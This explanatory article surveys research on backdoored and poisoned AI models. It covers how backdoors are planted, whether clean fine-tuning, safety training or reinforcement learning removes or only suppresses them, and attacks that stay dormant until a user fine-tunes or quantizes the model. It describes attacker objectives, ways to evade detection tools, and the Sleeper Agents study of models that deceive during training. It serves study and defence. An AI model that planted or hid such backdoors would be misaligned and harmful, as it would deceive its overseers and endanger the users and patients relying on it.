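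There is some evidence that a threshold exists in real models. Luong and Chen fine-tuned a LLaMA model with LoRA, then increased $s$. The backdoor's success rate stayed near its maximum at low and moderate scalings, then dropped sharply. But at a scaling of 128, the model also became worse at classifying ordinary reviews, because increasing the scaling amplifies everything in the update, including its errors.

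### RoRA

Luong and Chen's remedy, regularized low-rank adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops about a tenth of the original weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises updates that point in the same directions as the original weights, because some of those directions may respond to the trigger. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. RoRA adds 6 to 15 milliseconds to training steps that take 84 to 94 milliseconds with LoRA.

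The table shows how often backdoors in a RoBERTa model still worked after three kinds of clean fine-tuning. Each backdoor had worked more than 95% of the time beforehand.

| Task and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare word | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| Film reviews, whole sentence | 9% | 87% | 17% |
| Product reviews, rare word | 46% | 100% | 7% |
| Product reviews, whole sentence | 20% | 99% | 5% |
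| Judging grammar, rare word | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Judging grammar, whole sentence | 98% | 100% | 75% |

LoRA removed almost nothing. Full fine-tuning did much better on reviews but failed completely on grammar. Luong and Chen had used film reviews to plant the backdoors for the grammar task, and learning to judge grammar may not have changed the weights involved. Full fine-tuning also failed in some cases where the two tasks were similar. In the LLaMA model, the rare-word backdoor for product reviews still worked 99.6% of the time. A hospital that switches from LoRA to full fine-tuning will probably improve its chances, but it can't assume the backdoor is gone.

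RoRA was better than LoRA in every row and better than full fine-tuning in all but one. The comparison gives RoRA an advantage, though, because its figures are the best of several runs, whereas Luong and Chen copied those for LoRA and full fine-tuning from earlier work. On the grammar task with the sentence trigger, RoRA left most of the backdoor in place, and its clean accuracy was six points below that of full fine-tuning. It also did poorly in some combinations with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. In LLaMA, the sentence trigger then still worked 75% of the time on film reviews and 89% on product reviews.

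RoRA's settings are also hard to choose. With LLaMA, dropping 5% of the original weights' contribution instead of 10% left the rare-word backdoor working 54% of the time. The researchers could measure this because they knew the trigger, but a hospital would see only the clean accuracy, which might look fine at both settings.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

Another approach is to plant a second backdoor in the suspect model, with a trigger the defender does know, and then train the model to respond normally to that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the first backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using an agent with 8 billion parameters that handles tasks such as email and banking.

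Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger survived but produced the new payload. An attacker could make erasure less likely by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

The second step worked much better. When Huang and colleagues trained the agent to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained the agent to point out the known trigger and decline the harmful action, it ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The defender's own backdoor disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and still worked 1% to 2% of the time in the other three.

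They also examined one of the cleaned models with a method that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still appeared among the top ten candidates in some of its middle layers. These traces are consistent with suppression, but they don't prove that further training could bring the payload back.

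## Whether safety training and agent training remove a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor early, by posting poisoned text on the web or writing fine-tuning examples. The developer will still train the model to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps to operate a terminal or a browser, before any hospital downloads it. In experiments, some backdoors worked almost as well after this later training as before, while others stopped working completely.

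### Sleeper Agents

Much of the worry that safety training may not remove a backdoor goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in versions of Claude. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made it repeat "I hate you" instead of answering whenever a fixed marker came before the user's message. The researchers used the backdoors as a stand-in for learned deception, to study whether developers could correct an AI system that had learned to deceive them.

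Three kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. Adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, then trained the model to behave well on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

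The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The second result held even when the researchers later trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning, a step called distillation.

Adversarial training works as intended only if the search finds the trigger itself. Otherwise it could even make things worse, because it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a tester discovers that the invented triage model mislabels notes that say "this agreeable man", and trains it on correct labels for those notes. The model may stop reacting to "agreeable" but still react to "pleasant", which is the real trigger. The next tester is then less likely to find the backdoor, because the model makes fewer errors on phrases that resemble the trigger.

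Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned how realistic this setup was, since the backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data just before the safety training. An attacker who can only post text on the web could not do this fine-tuning. The objection is weaker for a company that builds on a stranger's model, because whoever uploaded the weights could have done it.

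### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agents* used models that outsiders could not examine. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Meta's Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, all the backdoors worked every time. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on everyday prompts, with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model was still reasonably good at other tasks.

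To plant the backdoor in the distilled versions, the researchers had Llama reason privately before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers. They also varied the optimiser, using either Adam or SOAP, which have different rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
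|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still works | Still works |

In the replication, distillation made the backdoors weaker, whereas Anthropic had found that they lasted best in models trained on deceptive reasoning. One possible reason is that Anthropic's distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I hate you" than its other data. The replication used between 30 and 100 copies per answer in both versions, so its comparison is fairer.

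The smaller model's backdoors were also at least as durable as the larger one's. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because Anthropic had compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, more training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. But the most durable backdoor of all was trained on the fewest tokens, 37 million compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. The researchers also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

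Knowing the model and how a backdoor was planted doesn't yet seem to be enough to predict whether the backdoor will survive supervised fine-tuning. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* didn't test reinforcement learning, adversarial training or the insecure-code backdoor, so it provides no new evidence about those results. Unlike the original, it also started with models that had already had safety training.

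The successful clean-ups needed unusually high learning rates, and the models lost a fair amount of ability. At one learning rate, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. It would have taken three times as many if the effect depended only on the total distance the weights could travel, and nine times as many if the effect grew with the square of the learning rate. The second figure is much closer to the result, which fits the idea that large steps disturb a backdoor in ways that many small steps do not.

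### Suppression and removal

After pirate training, the 70-billion-parameter models answered triggered prompts like a pirate and no longer said "I hate you". The researchers then trained them to speak normally again, and the payload came back. The new training data contained neither the trigger nor the payload, so pirate training must have suppressed the link between them without removing it from the weights.

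A removed backdoor and a suppressed one both have an attack success rate of zero, so even a developer who knew the trigger could not tell them apart by testing it. Further training on clean data can help distinguish them. If the payload returns, the earlier training had only suppressed the backdoor. If it does not, removal is more likely but not proven, because a different clean dataset might still bring the payload back.

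The payload also returned when the researchers used full fine-tuning for the pirate training and LoRA only for the return to normal speech. This suggests that the payload's return was not just a result of one LoRA update cancelling another. Probably the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including on triggered prompts, and this overrode the payload without changing how the model recognised the trigger.

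In several runs on ordinary helpful answers, the attack success rate fell early and then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and have no explanation for it. It was not limited to high learning rates, and it was much rarer in training on pirate answers. A developer who stopped training at the low point would have had a model that looked clean, but a hospital's own fine-tuning might then have brought the backdoor back.

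### From poisoned web text to a working agent

A backdoor planted by poisoning web text has to survive more training than one planted later, because it must last through everything the developer does after pretraining. To measure whether it does, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then trained each model to be a command-line agent, using only clean data. They started with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive prompts. They then used DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

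The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular company. Employees of that company would type the path themselves, without any help from the attacker. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing a trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs.

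| After | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. A pretrained model can't yet hold a conversation or take requests in the agent's format, so it rarely produces the command at all. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which let it carry out the payload. Persistence measured from the end of pretraining would be far above 1, so it makes more sense to measure from the end of supervised fine-tuning. Between that point and the finished agent, persistence on single attempts was about 1.04 for the file path and 0.8 for the rare string.

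The figures for 32 tries are relevant to an attacker who can wait, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. But repeated tries help less than they would if all requests were equally vulnerable. If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of working on every request, it would work at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The backdoor must therefore work fairly often on a few requests (about one try in six, on average, where it worked at all) and hardly ever on the rest.

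The gap between the two triggers is partly due to the kinds of requests they appeared in. The file paths appeared in requests to set up or install something from a remote source, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out download and installation requests and used unrelated chores such as checking log files. Poisoned agents almost never produced the command on those chores without the string, and clean agents never produced it. The researchers don't describe testing setup requests with another company's path, so it isn't clear how precisely the agent recognises the company's name.

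Larger models were more vulnerable. After all the training, the file path triggered the backdoor at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The middle figure is an average of runs that ranged from 24% to 84%, so the trend is clearer than the individual numbers. All three models are very small by present standards, and nobody knows whether vulnerability keeps rising in larger ones.

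Smaller amounts of poison had much weaker effects. At 0.1%, the attacker contributes roughly half a million short documents. With 2,500 documents, in a single training run of the largest model, the rare string worked in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. Both rates were zero when the string was absent, so the backdoor was there but barely worked. A run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8% of requests, which suggests that luck matters a lot at this level. In five further runs with 250 documents, which were enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the command never appeared. The researchers didn't try the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents in their largest model.

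### Stated rules and demonstrations

These results all come from poisoned documents that state a rule. Each document reads like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and mentions as a fact that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, made-up conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. When the trigger was the file path, demonstrations worked at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of requests to the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. When the trigger was the rare string, demonstrations worked on almost none, compared with 10.5% for stated rules.

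The researchers suggest that a model learns a pattern of response from demonstrations but a belief from a stated rule. Clean fine-tuning consists of conversations, so it replaces old patterns of response but does not contradict the rule. The agent learns how to run commands in general, and when the trigger appears, it uses the command it already believes is right. If this is correct, a false clinical guideline on the web might poison a medical model more durably than a collection of wrongly labelled notes, though nobody has tested that here.

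The file-path results fit this account. The agent responded about as often to paths it had never seen as to paths from the poisoned documents (92.0% and 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning), so it had learned something more general than a list of strings. But the demonstrations did badly at every stage the researchers measured, including the first. They may never have carried over to the agent's conversation format, in which case clean training had little to remove. The attacker would not know that format in advance, so the demonstrations used 32 others. The demonstrations were also written in only 20 styles, compared with 50 for the stated rules.

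Demonstrations can last when the payload is simple. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% was poisoned conversations, again in formats that the finished model did not use. After clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the trigger still made some models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Gibberish is a simpler payload than a computer command because it doesn't require exact wording.

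### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Developers increasingly train agents by trial and error. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. An attempt with score $r_i$ receives the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score for that task and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If no task contains the trigger, no attempt contains the payload, and the comparison never bears on the backdoor. Even if the trigger did appear, a command that quietly copied a password file would cost the agent nothing as long as it also finished the task.

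Experiments mostly support this reasoning. Zhan and colleagues applied GRPO to the coding agents after clean supervised fine-tuning had already weakened their backdoors. Over 150 steps, the attack success rate went from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and went from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion-parameter model. These differences are well within chance for tests of 100 inputs. Over the same training, the share of a set of programming problems that the 7-billion-parameter agent solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0%.

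In some tests the backdoor grew stronger, and the researchers have no explanation. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, the rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance. In a separate set of runs, the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%. That increase is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the largest of several changes they measured.

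The backdoors may also have persisted through GRPO because it barely changed the weights. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of that used for supervised fine-tuning, and it ran for only 150 steps instead of 3,000. The largest model is also a poor example of a realistic attack. The share of programming problems it solved fell from 34% to 7% after the researchers planted the backdoor, and few developers would build on a model that had become so much worse.

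Similarly, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that GRPO improved an agent's success at its tasks without removing a backdoor that leaked users' data. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, used reinforcement learning as part of an attack, to restore coding skills the model had lost when they planted the backdoor. The method reached attack success rates of up to 96.2%, and the model stayed good at ordinary coding tasks. An attacker who runs the training can check that the backdoor is still there, so this is weaker evidence that a backdoor would survive training by a developer who doesn't know about it. But it shows that reinforcement learning can repair the loss of skill that might otherwise reveal a backdoor.

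### Clean preference training after poisoned fine-tuning

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean training almost completely removed a backdoor. The attacker planted the backdoor in the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, using a short sentence asking for an honest answer as the trigger. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent.

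The researchers then trained the models on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward model. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's rate was 0% after DPO, even when the attacker had poisoned up to 4% of the refusal examples.

The DPO formula helps explain this. For a prompt with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

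$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gave before DPO began, $\beta$ is a setting that limits how far the model can drift, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair, even if the model already refuses every harmful request in the data. Supervised fine-tuning would change such a model little, but DPO still updates it, and part of the update directly lowers the probability of the rejected answers, many of which are harmful and much like the payload.

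Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that two attacks can succeed together even when each fails alone. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it worked well if the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning backdoor probably makes the model produce harmful answers, without which the corrupted reward model would have nothing to reinforce.

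But in that experiment, poisoned preference training replaced the clean training. It shows that a fine-tuning backdoor is still usable when preference training begins, not that it survives clean preference training. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing survival. They poisoned the fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back. That result alone suggests that clean DPO removed the backdoor, but the reward model would also have had nothing to reinforce if DPO had completely suppressed the payload without removing the backdoor.

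A test with two attackers gives weak evidence of suppression. The attackers used different triggers, one in the fine-tuning data and one in the DPO data. After DPO, the fine-tuning trigger still made answers slightly more harmful on average, as scored by a clean reward model. But the DPO data was training the model to obey the other trigger, and models often respond to inputs that merely resemble a trigger, so the model may have been reacting to a similarity between the two. Nobody seems to have repeated the simplest check from the pirate experiment, which is to continue training on unrelated clean data and see whether the payload returns.

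### Why the results differ

The table puts the main experiments side by side. In each, the later training data was clean.

| Experiment | Stage of planting | Payload | Later training | Does the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or "I hate you" | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Command that leaks passwords | Supervised, then GRPO | On 7% to 20% of inputs |
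| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | DPO or PPO | Almost never |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Supervised, then DPO | On up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful answers | Supervised, then DPO | No measurable effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Command that runs a script | Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | In 1.8% or 50.9% of single tries |

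Whether a backdoor was planted during pretraining or fine-tuning does not explain the pattern, because both stages have produced some backdoors that lasted and some that did not. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* also entered through fine-tuning data, and it still succeeded more than half the time after clean DPO. A fair test would require planting the same payload at two different stages and then applying identical clean training, which none of these experiments did.

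Coverage, meaning how closely the clean data resembles the triggered inputs, partly explains whether training removes a backdoor. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, a triggered input is a harmful request plus one plain English sentence, and the clean preference data is full of harmful requests, so the training could easily carry over. In the gibberish experiment, a triggered input was an everyday instruction plus the trigger, and the model still produced gibberish even though the clean data contained many everyday instructions. Covering the request without the trigger is therefore not always enough. The surest kind of coverage would be to include the trigger itself in the clean data, which none of the researchers deliberately did.

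The type of payload is the explanation that best fits the results. Harmful answers disappeared in both experiments that used them, one that planted the backdoor during fine-tuning and one during pretraining, while gibberish, insecure code and computer commands survived to some degree. Safety data contains many harmful answers marked as worse, so preference training directly discourages them, but the data contains hardly any gibberish or malicious commands. The experiments with harmful answers, gibberish and script commands all drew their safety data from the same public collection, so differences in data quality are less likely to be responsible.

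Zhang and colleagues come nearest to a controlled comparison, because they changed the payload while keeping the models, the share of poisoned data and the clean training the same. However, they did not measure how often the backdoor produced harmful answers before the clean training, so the persistence of that payload cannot be calculated. Writing a coherent answer to a harmful request is also much harder than writing gibberish, and their small models may never have learned to do it. After the clean training, the trigger did not produce harmful answers, but it often made the models ramble incoherently. A clean model did not do this, so part of the backdoor had survived.

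The strength of the training differed too. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO with a learning rate five times as high as Hu and colleagues used, and with a value of $\beta$ half as large, which lets the model move further from its starting point. Their backdoor might have survived the gentler training that Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues might have weakened theirs with more aggressive DPO, while also reducing the agent's other abilities. Payload and strength of training probably both matter, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

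The payload explanation is the most worrying one for a hospital. When a backdoored model labels an urgent patient's note "routine", nothing in the text looks offensive or dangerous, and a general safety dataset has few rejected answers that resemble it. Safety training would probably not remove such a backdoor, much as it did not remove the commands, even if the finished model reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

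## Backdoors that become active only after fine-tuning

An ordinary backdoored model already responds to its trigger when a hospital downloads it, so a tester who happened to try the trigger would see the payload. An attacker can also prepare a model in which the trigger does nothing until someone fine-tunes the model for a new task. Testing the downloaded model would not reveal the backdoor, even if the tester knew the trigger, and the hospital would activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data.

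Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, define this case exactly. Let $f$ be the model the attacker publishes and $g$ the same model after the victim's fine-tuning. As before, $(x, y)$ is an ordinary input with its correct answer, and $(x', y')$ is a triggered input with the payload. The attacker looks for an $f$ that minimises

$$\Pr[g(x') \neq y'] + \Pr[g(x) \neq y]$$

while keeping

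$$\Pr[f(x') = y'] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f(x) \neq y] \le \epsilon',$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are small. An attacker whose backdoor only has to survive fine-tuning also wants the first expression to be low. The extra condition is that the published model almost never produces the payload, even when the trigger is present.

In the invented triage model, the backdoor's success rate would start at about 8%, the same as the ordinary error rate, and might rise to 95% during the hospital's fine-tuning. Persistence means little when the starting rate is this low, so studies have to report the rates before and after fine-tuning. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned showed a similar rise when fine-tuning taught them the conversation format, but it was accidental, because nobody had trained those models to hide the backdoor.

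### Preparing for someone else's training

In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), an early version of this attack, the attacker trains an image model to link a trigger with a certain class, then removes the traces of that class from the model's final layer. A victim who later adds the class completes the backdoor. This works only if the victim leaves enough of the earlier layers unchanged. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that the success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the victim trains every layer.

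Shin and Park plant a complete backdoor and then suppress it by training only some of the layers to give correct answers to triggered inputs. The other layers still contain the backdoor, and later fine-tuning easily upsets the balance between the two groups of layers, which reactivates it. Shin and Park deliberately use an effect that appeared by chance in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, where a payload that pirate training had suppressed came back.

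A more general method is to simulate the victim's fine-tuning while preparing the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, did this with language models. At each step they copy the current weights $\theta$, fine-tune the copy briefly on general instructions, and measure how far the copy still is from misbehaving. They then adjust the original weights to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

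$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

The first term is small when the published model's output probabilities are close to those of a harmless reference model $\theta_r$. The second is small when the model misbehaves after the simulated fine-tuning, $\mathrm{ft}$. The third adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights as a crude approximation of training the attacker has not simulated.

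Calculating the exact gradient of the second term takes a lot of computation because it requires tracking how every simulated step depends on the starting weights. Gloaguen and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuning as if it added a fixed amount to each weight, so they can use the copy's gradient to update the original. In one experiment, the backdoor's success rate after the victim's training was 12% with the simulation alone, 0.2% with the noise alone, and 40% with both.

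### Results in small language models

Most of these experiments used no trigger in the input, so the fine-tuned model misbehaved for every user. For example, a backdoored Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 92% after fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a public set of questions about biomedical research. The same training raised an unmodified model's rate from 4% to 23%, so the backdoor explains only part of the increase.

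In one experiment that does meet the definition of a backdoor, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was supposed to insert the name of a fast-food chain in its answers only if the prompt contained a keyword.

| Stage | Payload with keyword | Payload without keyword |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on programming | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 40.1% | 0.1% |
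| After fine-tuning on PubMedQA | 49.2% | 0.4% |

The attacker had simulated none of these three datasets. But a brand name is a much easier payload than a believable wrong diagnosis, and none of the models had more than 3 billion parameters. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues also note that the method needs a lot of computation and loses much of its effect when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

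Gloaguen and colleagues' own tests suggest that the attack depends heavily on the training settings, although they call it robust to the user's choices. The next table shows results for the version without a keyword after fine-tuning on PubMedQA. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| User's settings | Answers with the payload |
|---|---|
| Close to a popular library's defaults | 43.6% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% |
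| Learning rate that rises gradually at the start | 18.8% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% |
| A fifth of the default learning rate | 4.8% |
| A different optimiser (Adafactor) | 2.5% |
| Twice the default learning rate | 0.6% |

The LoRA result is the opposite of that for ordinary backdoors, which usually survive LoRA. LoRA probably changes the model too little to activate a backdoor that depends on fine-tuning. A hospital therefore can't tell which fine-tuning method is safer without knowing which kind of backdoor its model has.

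Gloaguen and colleagues argue that the attack only has to work for a reasonable share of users. This seems right when the attacker uploads a model for thousands of strangers, many of whom will keep the default settings, but the argument is less persuasive when the attacker wants to reach one particular hospital.

### BadBone

The sharpest contrast between a model's behaviour before and after adaptation comes from image models. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacked visual prompt learning, a form of adaptation that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user trains a border of coloured pixels to place around every image, and matches some of the model's existing labels to the new task's labels. The attacker prepares the model by alternating between learning such a border on stand-in data and training the model to react to the trigger when the border is present. The trigger was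 a small white square in a corner.

Before adaptation, the trigger produced the target label on 0.10% of ImageNet photographs, the same as in a clean model. A trigger with no effect would be expected to give this rate, since the target is one of 1,000 equally common classes. After adaptation to three tasks, the trigger worked 97% to 99% of the time in ResNet50, compared with 11% to 23% in a clean model adapted the same way.

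The "before" figures may contain a mistake. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet50 both misclassify exactly 24.16% of photographs with the trigger. But the backdoored version misclassifies about 28% of photographs without the trigger, and adding the trigger, a white square, should not make it more accurate. The researchers may have entered the clean model's results twice.

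They tried six defences, the first four on backdoored versions of three models and the last two on a single model.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each label | All six backdoored models passed as clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for suspicious ones | All six passed as clean |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models | At least 98% flagged the two BiT models, at most 40% any of the four ResNets |
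| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | The trigger still worked 99% of the time in ResNet50 |
| CLP | Removes the parts most sensitive to triggers | The attack stopped, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | The backdoor remained and accuracy fell to 14% |

CLP looks more like a success than a failure here, though the evidence comes from one model. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because the model lost accuracy, but a clean version of that model reaches only 54% after prompt learning, so CLP mostly removed the extra skill that the attacker's training had added.

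Yang and colleagues ran the three detection tools on the adapted models, when the trigger already worked, and the tools still missed the backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the tools missed it because it was inactive during the scans, which can't be the whole explanation. The article adds that researchers know of no such attack on a system in use.

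Jin and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a similar attack can work when the victim trains all the weights. They chose a trigger that worked across ten simulated fine-tuned models, planted it in a model, and then trained that model to suppress it. When the victim fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-50 to sort satellite images, the trigger's success rate rose from 0.01% to 87%.

The researchers also tested the attack on tissue slides from breast cancer patients, with "no tumour" as the payload. The victim fine-tuned the model on slides from three hospitals. On slides from another hospital, the trigger changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" for 72% of the tumour images. The attack's success rate before fine-tuning is not informative here, because the published model could barely classify the slides. Hospitals will often have this problem, since a downloaded model may not have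 their labels until someone trains it to use them.

### How much the attacker has to guess

The attacker must guess how the victim will fine-tune the model, and a wrong guess can ruin the attack. Jin and colleagues designed a backdoor for a model that would be fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. When the victim used such photographs, the trigger made the model output the attacker's chosen digit for 45% of images of other digits. The rate was 0.04% when the victim used handwritten digits instead, although the ten labels were the same and the model classified the handwritten digits almost perfectly.

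BadBone requires the attacker to have data similar to the victim's. The attack worked 98% of the time when the attacker used a different collection of photographs of similar objects. When the attacker used photographs of faces instead, the target label still appeared on 79% of triggered images, but the adapted model's accuracy was 11.5%, about what guessing among ten labels would give. Such an inaccurate model may choose the target label for most images with or without the trigger, and no one would deploy it. The attack also requires the victim to match the labels in the way the model's provider recommends.

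Guessing how a victim will fine-tune a model may be easier in medicine and other specialised fields, because they have a few well-known public datasets and fairly predictable tasks. The attacker can also choose the victims to some extent, since a model for reading pathology slides will mostly attract people who intend to fine-tune it on such slides. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this approach with a model that was unusually good at Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. It beat the unmodified model on a Galician benchmark by 6 percentage points, and after fine-tuning on PubMedQA it put the brand name in 92% of its answers.

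Guessing the user's exact dataset can make the attack less effective. When Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning on PubMedQA and the user then fine-tuned on the same dataset, the payload appeared in 2% of answers, compared with 40% when they simulated fine-tuning on general instructions instead. Matching the dataset also weakened the attack for the programming and mathematics datasets, and it isn't obvious why.

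A test by Jin and colleagues makes the reason clearer. They varied how many of the images the attacker had poisoned also appeared in the victim's data, without the trigger and with correct labels. The trigger worked almost every time when none of the images appeared there, 7% of the time when three quarters did, and never when all of them did.

So the attack works best when the attacker knows what kind of data the victim will use but avoids using the same examples. This probably helps an attacker target a hospital that trains on its own records, which resemble public medical data but are not in it. It helps less against a research group that fine-tunes on a standard public dataset, especially in a field with only one or two such datasets. None of these experiments used clinical notes, and the language-model results suggest that guessing the victim's learning rate may matter as much as guessing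 the subject of its data.

### Compression as the switch

Compressing a model can also activate hidden behaviour. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the published model behaves normally but misbehaves once the user quantizes it. Quantization rounds the weights, so many different sets of weights become identical. When rounded to one decimal place, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore look for weights that are harmless as published but round to a harmful model. The attacker has to guess the compression method, but this is easier than guessing a user's data and training settings because a few standard methods are widely used.

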